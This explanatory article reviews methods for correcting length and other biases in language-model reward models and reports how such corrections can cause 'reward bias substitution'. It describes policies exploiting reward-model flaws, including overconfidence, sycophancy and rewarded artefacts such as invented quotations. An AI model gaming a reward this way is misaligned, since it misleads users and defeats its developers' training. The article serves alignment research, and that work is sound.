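Training makes one head of the reward model track length and keeps the other head, which scores quality, uncorrelated with length. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy only on the quality score.

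This also discards length where readers want it. As Lamparth and colleagues report, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found that separate heads more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators preferred the longer answer. Bu's own method keeps the length head but multiplies its score by a weight that depends on the prompt:

score = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy's answers in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 28%, although the resulting policy's answers were shorter (228 tokens against 261). This result comes from only one training run and one model judge.

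### Calibrating the finished scores

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model alone and adjust its output:

corrected score = score − m(length)

Here m(length) is the average score of answers of about that length, taken from a smooth curve. The adjustment raised the scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench by an average of 2.93 points.

Lamparth and colleagues retested calibration with five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. When they pooled all the prompts, calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the second correlation is the one that affects users.

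Suppose, for example, that a reward model gives 2 points to both a 50-word and a 150-word answer to an easy question, and 4 points to both a 250-word and a 350-word answer to a harder one. Length doesn't affect the score within either question, but across all four answers the best-fitting line rises by 0.008 points per word. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation, but it also puts the 150-word answer 0.8 points below the 50-word one, which introduces a preference for brevity that the original scores did not have.

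Answers chosen with calibrated scores won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons against answers chosen with uncalibrated scores, depending on the reward model. On maths questions, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein's projection did better in the same test, winning more than 50% of comparisons for four of the five reward models but 46.2% for the fifth. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

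### Adding pairs that break the link

The last approach changes the data. Suppose that a dataset has n pairs in which only one answer contains a list, and that the list wins a share s of them. If the developer adds m pairs in which the list loses, its new share is

s × n / (n + m)

This equals one half when m = n(2s − 1). In the Skywork data, where the structured answer won 65.5% of such pairs, the developer would need 310 new pairs for every 1,000 old ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on edited pairs of this kind, with the mixed results described earlier.

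Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) used an early version of the method in *OffsetBias*, making 8,504 pairs in which the worse answer was more attractive. To produce some of the worse answers, they had GPT-4 write a similar but different instruction and answer that instead. For the request about an uncrowded Italian town, the rejected answer might be a polished guide to Italy's most visited cities. They threw out pairs that two existing models already judged correctly. Adding the rest to the training data improved a model judge in every category of the benchmarks they used. One of the six biases they had identified in model judges, a preference for commonly known facts over text that does what the instruction asks, resembles fame bias.

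Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) added pairs designed to separate length from content. Lamparth and colleagues report that the trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that adjusts for length, rose from 19% to 37%. However, the test of the reward model used only pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so it could not have shown whether the model scored short answers too highly.

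Developers can also give existing pairs more or less weight, as *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) does. The weights correlated only weakly with length (−0.23). But the retrained reward model's accuracy on one set of easy safety comparisons fell by 44 points. The method had reduced the weight of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, and the reward model then scored short refusals of harmless requests too highly.

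### How a correction can strengthen another bias

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of outcome "reward bias substitution". After a correction, training still makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the remaining biases still raise scores. If two features are correlated, no longer rewarding one also changes how often the other appears.

Length has many such connections. Language models often hedge and elaborate when they are unsure, so a penalty on length can remove expressions of doubt along with padding. Length is also related to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers to people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt.

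The effect is easiest to see with two features. Suppose the reward model gives a points for each standard deviation of length and b points for each standard deviation of confidence, and neither makes an answer better. Let ρ be the correlation between them among the starting model's answers. If both features follow a normal distribution, ideal training shifts their averages by

shift in length = (a + ρb) / β

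shift in confidence = (b + ρa) / β

Let a = b = 0.1 and β = 0.1, and let ρ = −0.5 because longer answers are less confident. The developer then removes the reward for length.

| | Points for length | Points for confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| After the correction | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The correction changed the reward model exactly as the developer intended, without changing its reward for confidence. But the policy's shift towards confidence doubled, because the reward for length had been favouring long, hedged answers.

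With ρ = +0.5, the same correction would also have reduced the shift in confidence, from 1.5 to 1.0. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as redirection, so substitution in their sense does not always mean that a second bias has grown.

### Why a fixed test set cannot show the outcome

To judge whether a correction succeeded, we also need to know how it affected quality. Suppose that quality in this example is accuracy, that the reward model also rewards accuracy, and that accuracy is uncorrelated with confidence. Removing the reward for length then changes average accuracy by −σa/β, where σ is the correlation between length and accuracy in the starting model's answers. The table applies the same correction to four starting models.

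| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Two other outcomes are possible. In neutral substitution, another bias changes but quality stays the same. In a silent failure, neither changes.

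The reward model, the correction and the test answers can be identical in all four rows, since only the starting model differs. Any score a developer calculates from those test answers must then be identical too. Lamparth and colleagues prove their theorem with a very similar construction. The theorem holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer, and it covers ranking accuracy, correlation with length and style-adjusted accuracy. A larger test set would have the same limitation.

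Tests based on rankings also can't detect changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves the gap between every pair of scores, the rankings stay the same, but the policy trains as if β had doubled.

The theorem proves only that such scores can fail to distinguish the outcomes, so they can still be useful. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance under best-of-n selection and 0.61 with performance after reinforcement learning. A developer can reasonably use a fixed test set to reject poor reward models, but should not rely on it to approve a correction.

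### A length penalty in practice

To see whether substitution happens in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a public reward model and a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt, and trained with four random seeds at each penalty. They then tested the trained models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended quiz questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, each model's output also included an estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

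| Measure | Starting model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Quiz answers that were right | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Multiple-choice answers that were right | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
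| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. With a penalty of 8, the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on the quiz, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked without side effects. Sycophancy did not change significantly, despite its association with short answers.

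The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that it made the policy more confident. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 points of the 19-point increase came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the policy had learned to earn reward by sounding sure, or count refusals.

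The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for quiz accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and most of the changes at a penalty of 4 could be due to chance. The experiment covered only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

This reward model has many other biases that a policy could exploit. In a separate audit, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested 17 suspicious features and found ten that it rewarded but a strong model judge rated unfavorably. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

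### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two comes only from the retest described above. Twelve others reported better answers after training or selection but did not measure enough other biases to rule out that another bias had replaced the corrected one. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers.

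None of the 30 works provided all the evidence needed to establish a clean success, though that standard is demanding and many of the methods may work well. The most worrying omission is that none measured how confident the trained policy's answers sounded, even though many of the corrections targeted length, which is closely related to hedging.

### Testing the trained policy

The proposed remedy is to measure the answers that users would receive. The developer trains two copies of the same language model, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version. Best-of-n selection can replace this training and takes less compute. The developer then compares at least the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the two sets of answers. This comparison would reveal the rise in confidence and the fall in accuracy in the harmful row of the earlier table.

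Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements always identify the correct outcome if the developer can measure true quality and has a complete list of spurious features. The proof is short because the measurements are the same quantities that define the outcomes. They also recommend repeating the test with a starting model from another family and reporting how much the correction changed the spread of the scores.

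If quality falls, the developer can try weaker versions of the correction. Suppose each extra hundred words is worth 0.2 points to readers, but the reward model gives 0.5. Subtracting 0.3 removes only the excess, while subtracting the full 0.5 undervalues detail. If some partial correction improves the answers, the full one was too strong, and if none does, the correction was probably removing useful information. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) carried out a similar search with its own method. A weight of 0.1 left most of the bias, a weight of 10 damaged the reward model's accuracy, and a weight of 1 worked best. However, the paper measured accuracy on RewardBench, which has the limitation that the theorem describes.

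### Missing features and partly useful ones

Removing the bias depends on having a measure of true quality. TriviaQA's answer key provides one for trivia questions, but there is no answer key for a request to recommend a pleasant Italian town. A model judge that shares the reward model's biases will give high scores to the same mistakes.

The list of features is also never complete. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a clean result rules out substitution only among the features the developer measured. Correcting more biases at once helps, but quickly becomes laborious. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* adjusts selected neurons for five biases, with seven possible settings for each, and its search tried 100 of the 16,807 combinations. Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If a developer checks 20 unaffected features at the usual 5% level,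 on average one will appear to have changed.

Averages can also hide changes. A policy that became overconfident about medicine and too hesitant about history might show no change in average confidence.

Features that are only partly informative, such as length, are even harder to deal with. Length usually counts as relevant under the definition given earlier, so the test would not flag a correction for headings that made answers longer, even if most of the extra length were padding. Measured quality might fall and reveal the problem, but only if the quality measure penalised padding.

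Fame is partly informative, and a penalty based on Wikipedia page views would lower Florence's score even for a traveller who wanted the greatest Renaissance art. Fame is also missing from the recommended list, and it would be difficult to project out without pairs that differ only in fame.

A correction for length could make fame bias worse. An answer that recommends Mantua may need an extra sentence to explain where it is and why it is worth visiting, while one that recommends Florence does not. A length penalty would then favour the Florence answer. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a developer who measured only length, confidence and sycophancy would not notice the effect.
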